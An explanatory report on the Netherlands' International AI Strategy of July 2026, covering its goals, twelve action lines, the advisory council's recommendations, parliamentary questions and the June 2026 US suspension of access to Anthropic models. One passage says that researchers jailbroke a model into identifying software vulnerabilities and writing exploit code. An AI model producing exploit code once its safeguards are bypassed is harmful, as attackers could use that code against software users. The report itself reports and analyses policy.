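# The Netherlands' International AI Strategy of July 2026

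## What did the Dutch government publish in July 2026?

The Dutch International AI Strategy is a 12-page statement of what the Netherlands will seek on artificial intelligence (AI) within the European Union, from other governments, in international bodies and in talks with technology companies. Three members of the government sent it to parliament on 3 July 2026: Tom Berendsen, the minister of foreign affairs; Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the minister for foreign trade and development cooperation; and Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary for the digital economy and sovereignty. A state secretary is a junior minister responsible for part of a ministry's work, in Aerdts's case at the economics ministry. The Dutch government's English press release calls Aerdts a minister.

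Both chambers of parliament received the strategy. The English press release mentions only the House of Representatives, the directly elected lower chamber, but Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts (2026) addressed a covering letter of the same date to the president of the Senate. They wrote that recent developments in advanced AI models show how quickly the technology's importance is growing. They cited a papal encyclical of 26 May on protecting human beings in the age of AI as a sign of how intense the public debate has become. They added that the strategy fulfils a motion from the House and a promise to a senator.

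Dutch ministers routinely announce policy by letter to parliament. Members can question the ministers about the letter, debate it and pass motions asking for changes. The letter creates no duties for companies or citizens, because that requires a law, and it releases no money, because that requires a budget, which this strategy does not have. It is a political commitment that parliament can hold the ministers to. They have promised a written progress report every two years. A later cabinet could change the policy by sending another letter.

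The Dutch government's *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* opens with a summary and an account of where the Netherlands and Europe stand. The second half lists the commitments as twelve numbered action lines. Eight of them get only one paragraph each, so the document sets out general directions but seldom a detailed plan.

### From a chip machine to a chatbot

Much of the strategy is based on the idea of an AI value chain, which the ministers describe as running from raw materials and chips to cloud computing, data, models and applications.

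ASML, a company in Veldhoven in the south of the Netherlands, builds machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to project circuit patterns onto silicon. No other company sells such machines. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make chips designed by Nvidia, in California. Cloud companies such as Microsoft install tens of thousands of those chips in data centres and rent out the computing capacity, known as compute. OpenAI rents compute to train a model, which means processing vast amounts of text on the chips until the model predicts text well. It then needs more compute to run the model, because every answer also requires calculation. The chain ends with an application, such as ChatGPT, that a civil servant in Utrecht can use.

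The company or country that controls one link in the chain can hold up everything after it. The Dutch are strong near the beginning, and the ministers write that the semiconductor industry gives the country a unique position. The cabinet repeated this in its November AI vision, a broader letter that followed the strategy, calling ASML a "unique asset in the global AI stack", according to IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026). The Netherlands and the rest of Europe have a much smaller presence further along the chain. The ministers say Europe invests considerably less than the United States and China in its own advanced models, applications and infrastructure, and has little compute compared with the United States. American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the most advanced models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

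The civil servant in Utrecht therefore relies on several foreign companies. That reliance becomes a strategic dependence when it could harm security or the economy, either because supply stops or because a foreign government uses the threat of stopping it as pressure. Many imports do not meet that test. For example, ASML needs mirrors from the German company Zeiss, but Germany is an ally and a fellow EU member. *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026), a policy brief from the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, makes a similar distinction when it recommends partnerships as a way to avoid "undesirable dependencies".

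The ministers say full independence in the value chain is neither feasible nor desirable. They use "AI sovereignty" to mean fewer risky dependencies and secured access to the most advanced models, wherever those come from. They also want to invest in the parts of the chain where the Netherlands is indispensable or could become so. Harry Verweij, the special envoy who works on carrying out the strategy, took the same view in an interview that the Dutch government published. "The world is built on mutual dependencies," he said, and these bring opportunities for cooperation as well as risks.

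### The questions and the goals

The ministers summarize their analysis in three core questions. How can the Netherlands and Europe position themselves on international markets so that AI adds to their prosperity and competitiveness? How can they gain strategic autonomy and resilience in the value chain to protect their security and economy? How can they make sure AI develops in line with their values and human rights, with manageable risks to security and society?

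Each question has a matching goal. For competitiveness, the cabinet will help Dutch AI companies to export and will try to attract investment and talent, above all in fields where the country already does well: high-tech farming and food, logistics, chips and machinery, life sciences and defence. For sovereignty, it aims to reduce risky dependencies, keep Dutch knowledge relevant in the value chain, and use the influence of the European market, with its 450 million consumers. The goal of responsible and safe use covers norms, rules and technical standards, as well as countering AI-driven repression by autocratic regimes and opening AI's benefits to countries with little AI capacity.

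The ministers put competitiveness first because they regard it as a condition for staying economically and strategically relevant. Sovereignty comes second, to protect the country's interests, and responsible use third, to secure its values. They give this reasoning in one sentence and do not defend it. It is plausible for chips, where a commercial lead has clearly given a small country influence, but it is harder to see how selling more farming software would do the same.

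The strategy's subtitle, "AI for values, prosperity and resilience", puts values first, but this order doesn't determine which goal takes priority when they conflict. The ministers say they will weigh economic, security and rule-of-law interests together when choosing partner countries, and they give no rule for cases such as a valuable market with a poor human rights record.

### The twelve action lines

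The commitments refer repeatedly to like-minded countries, which share Dutch views on democracy, human rights and the rule of law, and to middle powers, which have real technological or diplomatic influence but are not superpowers. The ministers use the English phrase "middle powers" in the Dutch text without naming any. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* that the November AI vision names Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as middle powers.

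The AI Act is the EU's 2024 regulation on AI. It sets stricter duties for riskier uses and bans some outright. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, has its own AI treaty. REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is an international process that the Netherlands started in 2023. Compute governance means rules or oversight for large concentrations of computing capacity, on the reasoning that nobody can build the most powerful systems without that capacity. An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The best-known is the UK's AI Security Institute.

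In the numbering, the first digit gives the goal: 1 for competitiveness, 2 for sovereignty, 3 for responsible and safe use.

| Action line | The Netherlands will … |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Joint investment | press within the EU for large shared projects in AI infrastructure, chip design and chip production. |
| 1.2 Market access | use its embassies, trade missions and innovation schemes to help Dutch AI companies sell abroad and find investors. |
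| 1.3 Innovation partnerships | work with selected countries on developing the AI industry, sharing test sites and exchanging talent. |
| 1.4 Sustainable AI | promote energy-efficient AI and green data centres, and make its name as a leader in them. |
| 2.1 Managing dependencies | work with EU partners to reduce risky dependencies, encourage open and European language models, and secure access to AI that Europe lacks. |
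| 2.2 Value chain partnerships | form ties with countries that hold key positions in the chain, and talk more often with the companies in it. |
| 2.3 Europe's voice | push the EU to act as one bloc on AI towards other countries and technology companies. |
| 2.4 Protecting capabilities | use export controls and investment screening to guard sensitive AI, and explore compute governance with like-minded countries. |
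| 3.1 International norms | promote the AI Act, the Council of Europe treaty and UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation, and keep working on norms for military AI. |
| 3.2 Technical standards | support standards for safe and accountable AI, and look for a more active role in writing them. |
| 3.3 Rights and resilience | raise risks such as discrimination and disinformation in international bodies, and examine whether to found a Dutch AI safety institute. |
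| 3.4 Response to threats | work with other countries to detect, prevent and limit AI-driven cyberattacks, foreign interference and dangerous military uses. |

These commitments vary in firmness. The ministers promise only to explore compute governance, a bigger role in standards and the safety institute. The other commitments usually use the verb *zich inzetten*, to work towards something, which suits a country that needs the agreement of others but makes failure hard to prove. None of the commitments has a numerical target. Most of the dates are those of posts the Netherlands will hold anyway, such as its chairmanship of the Council of Europe in 2027 and its EU presidency in 2029, which the ministers intend to use to advance the agenda.

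Some action lines also serve goals other than the one they are listed under. For instance, the ministers include resilience against AI-driven threats in the sovereignty goal, but the action line on such threats, 3.4, is under responsible use. They expect the work on standards to make AI safer and also to give Dutch companies better access to markets, which is part of the first goal.

Much of the analysis before the action lines draws on earlier work. The ministers cite June 2025 advice from the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV, 2025) when they warn about the concentration of power in a few technology companies and what this means for democratic control. The AIV advises the government and parliament on foreign policy, both on request and on its own initiative.

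### What falls outside it

In a footnote on the summary page, the ministers write that national policy contributes to the same goals but falls outside an international strategy. The strategy therefore gives little or no space to schools, hospitals, the labour market and the government's own use of AI. The government addressed domestic policy four months later in its AI vision, *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published as a letter on 6 November. The letter covers data centres, small businesses and AI in health care, among other topics, and returns to some foreign questions, including ties with middle powers.

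The July strategy is about international policy, but it also covers some domestic measures, including export controls, investment screening and a possible Dutch safety institute. In both documents, the cabinet is still considering whether to found the institute.

### The press release and the English abstract

The English press release organises the strategy differently, under "three lines of action": targeted diplomacy, in Brussels and worldwide; new coalitions and partnerships; and stronger European AI capacity and infrastructure. These are a selection, mostly of methods, and don't correspond to the strategy's three goals or its twelve action lines. The press release omits export controls, compute governance, technical standards and the possible safety institute. It puts the training of diplomats at the top, although the strategy covers this mainly on its last page.

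The confusing label seems to be an accident of translation. Security Management's *Kabinet presenteert internationale AI-strategie* reprints the Dutch press release, which introduces the same three points with a phrase meaning "the cabinet is therefore focusing on", without giving a number or mentioning action lines.

Other differences between the two versions look more deliberate. The Dutch release begins with protecting Dutch interests and values, while the English one begins with contributing to "a safe, fair and responsible AI transition". In the Dutch version, new coalitions should strengthen the country's own industry, which the English version replaces with "innovation". Greater European clout becomes "collective resilience", and a stronger European industry becomes stronger industry "on both sides". The policy is the same, but the English text presents the Netherlands as a partner,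 while the Dutch text presents it as a country with interests to defend. Digital Government's *Government launches international strategy for responsible AI* (2026), an English summary from 7 July, is a better short guide because it keeps the strategy's three goals.

The second task in the Dutch summary is to strengthen AI sovereignty "including securing access to the most advanced AI models". The short abstract on the Dutch government's English website translates the surrounding passage closely but omits that clause, perhaps only to save space. A reader of the abstract could easily take sovereignty to mean replacing American models with European ones, whereas the Dutch summary also commits the country to keeping access to the best models.

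Access to the most advanced models appears by that name only in the summary of the Dutch text. The later description of the sovereignty goal does not mention it, and action line 2.1 refers more broadly to "necessary" AI capabilities, to be secured where Europe has too few of its own. The cabinet has nonetheless treated access as part of the strategy. In answers to parliamentary questions on 31 August 2026, it acknowledged that the Netherlands depends on American suppliers for the most advanced AI and cited the strategy as one place where it had explained why access matters.

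## Why did the Netherlands want an international AI strategy?

The House of Representatives asked for the strategy more than two years before the ministers sent it. In *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s*, a motion of 14 May 2024 that the House adopted, Six Dijkstra, Ceder and colleagues (2024) requested an overview of how AI could threaten Dutch society and the democratic rule of law, with measures to make the country more resilient. They also requested an international AI strategy to supplement the existing international cyber strategy. The new strategy would set out the diplomacy needed to counter the development and use of "disruptive autonomous systems" worldwide.

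The MPs observed that most advanced AI development happens outside Europe. They feared that AI could disrupt society, for example through automated cyber sabotage, mass surveillance or large disinformation campaigns, and that people could lose control of advanced autonomous systems. They did not define "disruptive autonomous systems", which could mean anything from armed drones to a future AI system that escapes human control. But their aim was clearly defensive. They asked for nothing on exports, investment or dependence on American suppliers, which take up much of the strategy the ministers eventually sent. An earlier version by Six Dijkstra, Ceder and Rajkowski (2024) contained the same requests, and a fourth MP, Kathmann, signed the amended one.

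The Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the government on long-term questions, had recommended a strategy for AI diplomacy in 2021, before the motion. The intelligence services and the national counterterrorism coordinator fulfilled the MPs' first request with a threat analysis in December 2024. The strategy did not appear until July 2026, and by then the arguments for having one had changed.

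### Who controls the technology

The cabinet later said that the AIV's advice of 17 June 2025 would help set the direction of the strategy. The council, chaired by former foreign minister Bert Koenders, agreed with the MPs that the country needed one. Unlike them, it worried mainly about who controls AI and how that affects democracy. It mentioned only in passing that some experts see AI as an existential danger to humanity.

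According to the AIV, a handful of mostly American companies built enormous collections of data by offering services that people and governments liked. They trained large language models on that data, which put them ahead in AI and now makes them still more powerful. They have also moved into the underlying infrastructure. Groups of national telecoms companies used to lay most intercontinental internet cables, but technology companies increasingly pay for whole cables themselves. Meta, for instance, plans one linking the United States, India, South Africa and Brazil. Companies such as Elon Musk's satellite operator Starlink, which Ukraine uses in its war with Russia, can also suddenly threaten to stop their services.

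The AIV called these companies quasi-sovereign because governments now need them for tasks such as detecting cyberattacks. Its point that Microsoft or Amazon was worth twice the Netherlands' gross domestic product (GDP) is weak evidence, because a company's market value is a stock of wealth and GDP is one year's output. Cables and satellites are better evidence, because a state cannot quickly replace them.

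The council was just as worried about governments. It wrote that leading American business figures had moved to the centre of power under Donald Trump, and that human rights and the rule of law had become an afterthought there. China and Russia use AI to watch their populations and political opponents, and autocratic governments from Myanmar to Egypt also use it for surveillance. The council described a widespread practice of "predicting" protests and arresting people in advance. Europe has little power to counter this. AI companies in the EU attracted almost €32.5 billion in investment between 2018 and the third quarter of 2023, compared with more than €120 billion for American companies.

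It is harder to establish how much AI has already harmed democracy, and the AIV was careful on this point. Its main example was Romania, where the constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024. The Romanian security services had reported large-scale manipulation of voters, partly with AI. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, examined the case and did not single out AI as the deciding factor. The AIV also found little scientific evidence for the common claim that AI lowers the quality of the media. It had a firmer example from the Netherlands, where the data protection authority had found problems with algorithms that the foreign ministry itself used to assess visa applications.

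### The argument from democratic values

The AIV concluded that AI needs public control, and that Europe will struggle to enforce its rules while it depends so heavily on the companies it regulates. The council therefore argued that Europe should also build its own AI industry to serve democracy, human rights and the rule of law, and ideally export its systems as an alternative to American and Chinese ones. It thought binding international rules would eventually be necessary. It added that the Netherlands has a constitutional reason to take part, because article 90 obliges the government to promote the international legal order.

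The AIV rejected the claim that European rules keep European technology small, which it said large technology companies promote in their own interest. It relied on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who instead blames Europe's fragmented digital market, its underdeveloped capital markets, bankruptcy laws and a business culture that discourage risk, and the lack of an active policy to attract foreign talent. The council also noted that China regulates AI strictly and still innovates quickly. That example proves little, since Chinese companies also have state support and a huge home market. Bradford's list is more persuasive. The AIV did accept, however, that overlapping rules and compliance costs hurt small companies.

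The Netherlands came first in a 2024 index of responsible AI, but the AIV considered its international attitude fairly passive. In the council's view, the country had enough expertise but lacked a clear position, despite a long series of visions, strategies and action plans, and responsibility was scattered across several ministries. The AIV also excluded the United States from the country's like-minded partners for the time being, "however much we would like to see that differently".

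### November 2025

The AIV had addressed its advice to a caretaker foreign minister, Caspar Veldkamp. By November, David van Weel held the post, and he told an AI conference in Eindhoven that the Netherlands was developing an international AI strategy. "AI will be part of everything we do in an international context," he said, according to IO+'s *Netherlands to draft an AI strategy to shape global governance* (2025). The AIV had already referred to a planned strategy in June. Van Weel also said that the Netherlands was one of the first countries to work on one. The United States and China had both published AI plans with a strong international side that summer.

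Van Weel's speech combined the motives that had built up since 2024. He shared the MPs' concern about control, asking whether humans would stay in charge or the machines would take over, and compared the rise of AI to the invention of the atomic bomb. He wanted to work through the EU, NATO and the UN to shape the rules before Washington and Beijing did, but warned that Brussels risked becoming a "Silicon Valley of regulation". He called rules on ethical AI essential but said they should not slow innovation. Five months earlier, the AIV had asked the government to argue publicly against the idea that regulation necessarily slows innovation.

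The Senate had become involved shortly before. *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts, 2026) mentions a promise to Senator Van Rooijen on 4 November 2025 (promise T04108). Van Weel probably made it during the Senate's annual debate on Europe that day, since he and Van Rooijen were both listed as present (Eerste Kamer, *Algemene Europese Beschouwingen*, 2025). The ministers considered the promise fulfilled once they had sent the strategy, so it presumably concerned sharing the document with senators.

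### The cabinet's answer to the AIV

The cabinet replied to the AIV on 12 December 2025, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Economische Zaken* (2025). It "fully" endorsed the AIV's call for an integrated international approach but disagreed with it about the United States. The cabinet considered cooperation with the Americans on AI still essential for geopolitical, economic and military reasons. In response to each of the five recommendations, it mostly described existing policy and left the new choices to the coming strategy.

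The AIV's first recommendation was to keep three EU laws: the AI Act, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of the largest ones. The AIV wanted the government to use them to stop big technology companies from gaining more power, while helping smaller European firms to innovate. The cabinet agreed, and pointed to a publicly funded "AI factory" in Groningen, where companies and researchers will be able to develop and test AI, and to a Dutch scheme that lets businesses ask how the AI Act applies to their products. It also argued for simpler EU rules that would still achieve their purpose. The European Commission had just proposed some simplifications, but the cabinet had not yet taken a position on them.

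The second recommendation was to lead a group of European countries in building an alternative to foreign AI, working especially with France and Germany. The AIV wanted a survey of the most critical digital dependencies, a plan with a timetable for reducing them, and government purchasing that would create demand for European suppliers. The cabinet saw "opportunities" for this role and listed innovation pacts with Germany, France and the United Kingdom, and a new consortium with Germany, France and Italy to support digital public goods. It accepted the point about purchasing. It wrote that ministries were already studying dependencies, but that the subject was too sensitive for it to publish much. That may well be true, but outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the dependencies are shrinking.

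The AIV also asked for a single vision connecting domestic and foreign policy. It wanted regular consultation between senior officials of different ministries, more AI expertise in government, and one Dutch contact point for foreign partners. In its reply to the Tweede Kamer, the cabinet cited five existing policy documents as evidence of a coherent vision, although the AIV had complained that a collection of documents like these had not produced one. The cabinet also mentioned working groups between ministries and a planned AI competence centre, but no contact point.

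In its fourth recommendation, the AIV urged the Netherlands to lead initiatives at the Council of Europe, the OECD, the UN and elsewhere to make AI safer and more transparent and to eliminate its most harmful forms. It suggested joining the network of AI safety institutes, and perhaps creating a register in which countries would share their reasons for refusing particular AI investments. The cabinet answered with a long account of past work, including REAIM and two UN resolutions on military AI. It acknowledged that the prospects for international norms on military AI were poor because some major powers took little notice of them. It did not say which initiatives the Netherlands would lead in future, because the strategy would be an opportunity to choose them.

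The AIV's last recommendation was to help like-minded countries in the Global South build parts of their own AI infrastructure. This was partly a response to what some experts call digital colonialism, in which poorer countries adopt AI systems that reflect the language and politics of America or China. The cabinet listed several projects, including research into how EU digital laws could work in those countries, but conceded that a more ambitious approach still had to be worked out.

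### What reached the July strategy

The table compares the AIV's main requests with the ministers' commitments of July 2026. The verdicts cover only the strategy, so a request the ministers left out of it may still be part of domestic policy.

| What the AIV wanted | What the ministers promise in the strategy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **1.** Hold on to the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act | To promote the AI Act and help put it into effect; they do not mention the other two | Weakened |
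| **1.** Argue against the idea that regulation necessarily harms innovation | Nothing | Dropped |
| **2.** Lead a group of European countries, working closely with France and Germany | To take initiatives within the EU as a whole; they single out neither country | Weakened |
| **2.** Plan the reduction of critical dependencies, with a timetable | To work on reducing risky dependencies, without a timetable | Weakened |
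| **2.** Build a European cloud | Nothing specific | Dropped |
| **3.** Join domestic and foreign policy in one vision | "One coherent narrative" abroad; domestic policy followed in the November AI vision | Postponed in part |
| **3.** Create a single contact point | Central coordination, with no contact point | Dropped |
| **3.** Increase AI expertise in government | To train diplomats and other officials who work internationally | Adopted |
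| **4.** Take the lead in international initiatives | To concentrate on a few coalitions, without a definite list | Postponed |
| **4.** Link up with the AI safety institutes' network | To seek to join its successor, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Adopted |
| **4.** Consider a register of refused AI investments | To screen investments, without a register | Dropped |
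| **5.** Help countries in the Global South build their own AI infrastructure | To widen access to AI's benefits, hold talks and help build capacity on standards | Weakened |

The two requests that the ministers adopted in full are relatively cheap and uncontroversial. The ministers were more hesitant where the AIV wanted a deadline, a new office or a confrontation with large technology companies.

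The ministers gave no reason for leaving out the contact point. They call central coordination a precondition for success, but each ministry keeps its own responsibilities, and a Canadian or Japanese official will not learn from the strategy whom to contact. Harry Verweij, the special envoy, may fill that role in practice, but the strategy does not mention his post.

The AIV discussed cloud computing more explicitly in its analysis than in its numbered recommendations, which referred more generally to the layers of technology on which AI depends. It cited a January 2025 report in which the Netherlands Court of Audit warned that working in foreign clouds increasingly puts society at risk of disruption. The AIV added that most government information is in American clouds. In March 2025 the House had voted for a tender for a government cloud. The AIV thought that a purely Dutch system would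 suit highly critical material such as state secrets, but that Europe needed shared infrastructure to reach a sufficient scale, and it called building a European cloud critical.

The cabinet did not mention cloud computing in its December reply. The Dutch government's strategy mentions it only in the description of the value chain and in action line 2.2, as a possible subject for partnerships with countries that hold key positions in that chain. Such partnerships could reduce the reliance on American cloud companies, or deepen it if the partner is the United States. Where the government stores its own data is a domestic matter, which may partly explain the omission. But a European cloud would need the cooperation of other EU countries, so it would fit naturally in an international strategy.

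The strategy also falls short of the original motion. The MPs had asked for a strategy built around the problem of "disruptive autonomous systems", but the ministers treat it as one concern among many. They consider the motion fulfilled, though they do not use that phrase or set out a plan to stop anyone from developing such systems. They come closest in action line 3.4, where they promise to seek agreements on safe development, access and use to reduce the risk of misuse and uncontrolled escalation. They also chair UN talks on autonomous weapons and will explore compute governance.

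### Why it had become urgent by 2026

In their covering letter, Berendsen and colleagues gave recent advanced models and the sharper public debate as reasons for urgency. Their only example of that debate was *Magnifica humanitas*, a papal encyclical, which is a letter setting out Catholic teaching. It is an unusual reference for the government of a largely secular country, but it shows that concern about AI has spread well beyond technologists and security officials.

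The ministers were less specific about the technology, and did not name any model or explain what recent ones could do. They also did not mention the suspension of access to American models in June 2026, although it was a clear example of the dependence they wanted to reduce.

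## How would the Netherlands become less dependent on American AI?

The ministers sent their letter only two days after the suspension ended, but did not mention it. The suspension affected a new model from the American company Anthropic, which had released it in two versions on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, to find weaknesses in software before attackers did. By the weekend after the release, no customer could use either version.

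### The suspension of June 2026

On Friday 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the two models. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter gave no details of the security concern behind it. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

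The concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

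The legal ground was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions the letter relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, although the order also covered every Dutch and Canadian user.

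The letter also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, similarly argues that a user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, well before a court was likely to decide whether they were lawful.

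The US government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for a selected group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June, 18 days after the controls began, it lifted them for both models (Axios, 2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*). Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the US government to extend Mythos 5 access to its other partners, including those abroad, so foreign organisations continued to depend on Washington after the formal controls ended.

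*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A government request can therefore narrow access without any order that a customer could challenge.

The June events show that supply can stop suddenly, which is one of the ministers' two concerns about strategic dependence. They are weaker evidence for the other, that a foreign government will extract concessions by threatening to stop supply, because there is no sign that the US government wanted anything from Europe.

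### What the cabinet told parliament

Laurens Dassen, leader of the pro-European party Volt, asked the cabinet twelve questions in a committee debate on 25 June. The cabinet replied on 30 June in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI* (Aerdts, 2026). The table combines two questions about new ministerial bodies.

| Dassen's question | The cabinet's reply |
|---|---|
| Does the export ban do far-reaching harm to Dutch competitiveness? | The direct effect is small because good alternatives remain, including open models. A future ban could do more harm. |
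| What does the cabinet make of the warning on AI and cyber risk from the Five Eyes, an English-speaking intelligence alliance? | Models like Mythos threaten Dutch cybersecurity but can also improve it. Organisations must keep up basic security. |
| Will it create an AI council of ministers, or an interministerial committee? | No. A ministerial task force on future prosperity already covers AI. |
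| What will it do this week to catch up? | It announced nothing new. Europe has been behind for years, and the cabinet is consulting companies and experts. |
| Will it let public buyers favour European start-ups? | Perhaps for cloud and AI, but sparingly. |
| What does it think of European counterparts who are switching to Mistral and ChapsVision, two French suppliers? | It approves, and wants the Dutch government to move the same way. |
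| How will it carry out the EU's AI talent strategy? | The EU has no separate one. A Dutch talent strategy is on its way. |
| Will it talk to companies like Anthropic about coming to the Netherlands? | It is already in constant contact with leading foreign companies. |
| Should two new public bodies for innovation and investment be free from having to earn a return? | The investment institution, with €3–5 billion, must earn something, though less than the market rate. The cabinet has not decided about the innovation agency. |
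| Will the economics ministry put AI high on its agenda? | Yes. |
| Will it push for an emergency European summit? | No. EU governments already discuss AI regularly. |

Several of these ideas came from Volt's policy paper on AI, according to *Beantwoording vragen Volt over AI* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2026), the note in which civil servants advised Aerdts to send the replies. Dassen wanted new bodies and quick decisions, while the cabinet thought the existing bodies were enough.

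In the cabinet's first answer, Aerdts argued that the ban had not significantly disturbed fair competition, because American users had lost access too. That was true for the first two weeks, but by the time she replied, more than 100 American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, while comparable Dutch organisations had not. She mentioned the partial release but did not change her conclusion. A gap of a few days hardly matters, but a gap of a year could leave Dutch banks and power companies with more undiscovered software flaws than their American counterparts.

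Two MPs from D66, Aerdts's own party, submitted a longer set of 23 questions on 17 June in *Vragen van de leden Oualhadj en El Boujdaini* (Oualhadj and El Boujdaini, 2026). In her reply of 31 August, Aerdts (2026) confirmed that the US government had given the cabinet no advance notice and that Europeans had had no say or right of appeal. The MPs also asked whether access could demonstrably be used for geopolitical pressure. Aerdts acknowledged the dependence but did not answer the question about pressure.

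She also wrote that no European model matched Fable or Mythos, but that open models, which anyone can download and run, were getting close to the best. Anthropic's tests offer some support for this, since one of the models that reproduced the Amazon findings was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that has released Kimi models for download. But reproducing those findings was a single, fairly easy task. She also claimed, without citing evidence, that a system's abilities come largely from the software around the model. Such software helps the strongest models as well, so it would not necessarily close the gap.

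The MPs asked whether the government and the operators of vital infrastructure had a plan in case they lost access to American AI models. Aerdts replied that each organisation must make its own plan. A new cybersecurity act, in force since 15 August 2026, requires the organisations it covers to have a continuity plan. If they rely on an AI model, the plan must cover what happens if they lose it. The act also applies to central government, but she did not say whether ministries had such plans. The cabinet keeps its preparations for geopolitical incidents confidential, as it does its studies of dependencies, but MPs can ask for a private briefing.

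### What action line 2.1 promises

Action line 2.1 is the strategy's main response to this kind of disruption. The first of its four parts is to work within the EU on a joint approach to risky dependencies. The Netherlands is too small to build a rival to Anthropic by itself, and the 27 EU governments have more influence over American suppliers if they negotiate together than if they negotiate separately.

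Only the second part has a concrete example: the country encourages the development and use of "open and European" language models. The phrase doesn't make clear whether a model must be both, or whether an open Chinese model or a closed French one would also count. The two qualities protect against different things. Nobody can switch off an open model that a ministry has downloaded to its own computers, wherever its makers live. A closed European model can still become unavailable, but the company behind it is subject to European courts and governments.

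Third, where Europe lacks sufficient capacity, the Netherlands will work with EU partners to secure access to the AI it needs, with safeguards for security, reliability and fundamental rights. The ministers do not explain how they would secure this access, which could be through contracts with companies, an agreement with the US government or a joint European purchase. In August, Aerdts widened the group of partners to include like-minded middle powers, which action line 2.1 does not mention. Lastly, the ministers promise to take the initiative in strengthening and coordinating the EU's external relations on AI.

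The third part matters most in a crisis because, even in the best case, Europe is years away from matching the top American models. It is also the least developed part, since in June the Netherlands had no agreement that entitled it even to a warning.

### European and Dutch language models

The Dutch candidate for reducing dependence on American AI is GPT-NL, a language model. The research organisation TNO, the academic computing cooperative SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute set out to build it in 2023 with €13.5 million of public money. They wanted a model that Dutch organisations could inspect, trained on lawfully obtained data, and did not intend it to compete with models like Fable. The ministers do not mention it in the strategy, and Aerdts did not offer it to MPs as a substitute for American models.

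She pointed instead to EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM, two European projects that develop open, multilingual models, and to the cabinet's close contact with Mistral. Such models can translate, summarise documents and answer questions about a ministry's files in decent Dutch. That covers much office work, and for confidential files, a somewhat weaker model may be worth accepting if it runs on the government's own machines. But these models are poor replacements for Mythos, which organisations wanted because it could find flaws that other tools missed.

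In a more ambitious effort, France, Germany and the European Commission are preparing the Frontier AI initiative, which would set up a public-private body to develop AI systems that can compete with the best. They are still looking for partners. Of everything the cabinet described to MPs, this comes closest to an answer to the problem of June. The Netherlands has so far committed nothing to it, though Aerdts wrote that the country had expressed interest, with reservations, and was examining what it could contribute.

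The Dutch Digitalisation Strategy, a domestic programme, is supposed to increase the use of European models inside the Dutch government. Aerdts told Dassen in June that it would promote open and European models. By September she had to tell the House that she was lowering the programme's ambitions for lack of extra money, according to Van Trigt (2026), in *Aerdts moet ambities NDS bijstellen*.

### Computing capacity and the cloud

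Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 80%. The D66 MPs used these figures, which Aerdts traced to a June 2025 article by the research institute Epoch AI. She had no more recent source, so the figures are well over a year old in a fast-growing industry. The MPs wrote that Europe "controls" 5%, but the title of Epoch's article refers to what each country hosts. An American company's data centre in Frankfurt counts as European on that measure, so the share under European control is probably lower.

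The Commission's InvestAI plan is meant to raise €200 billion. The MPs dismissed this as mostly repackaged money. Aerdts disagreed, but confirmed that the €200 billion is a target for combined public and private investment and draws partly on existing EU programmes. She also kept to the cabinet's position that the market should pay in full for AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres. In March the cabinet had told the House that its budget had no room for the commitment needed to compete for a share of a €20 billion European fund for gigafactories. The MPs asked the cabinet to reconsider after June, and it declined. Private investors face an overloaded electricity grid, scarce land and a ban on the largest data centres at new locations.

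Despite the AIV's warning about American clouds, ministers could not tell MPs in a committee debate on 30 September 2026 which cloud suppliers the government pays, or how much. According to Reijner (2026), in *Frustraties in de Commissie Digitale Zaken*, the MPs' main question was how the government can know on whom it depends if it does not know whom it pays. This gap undermines the cabinet's approach, because reducing only the risky dependencies requires an inventory of all of them. The confidential analyses may contain part of this inventory, but they can hardly be complete if the spending figures do not exist.

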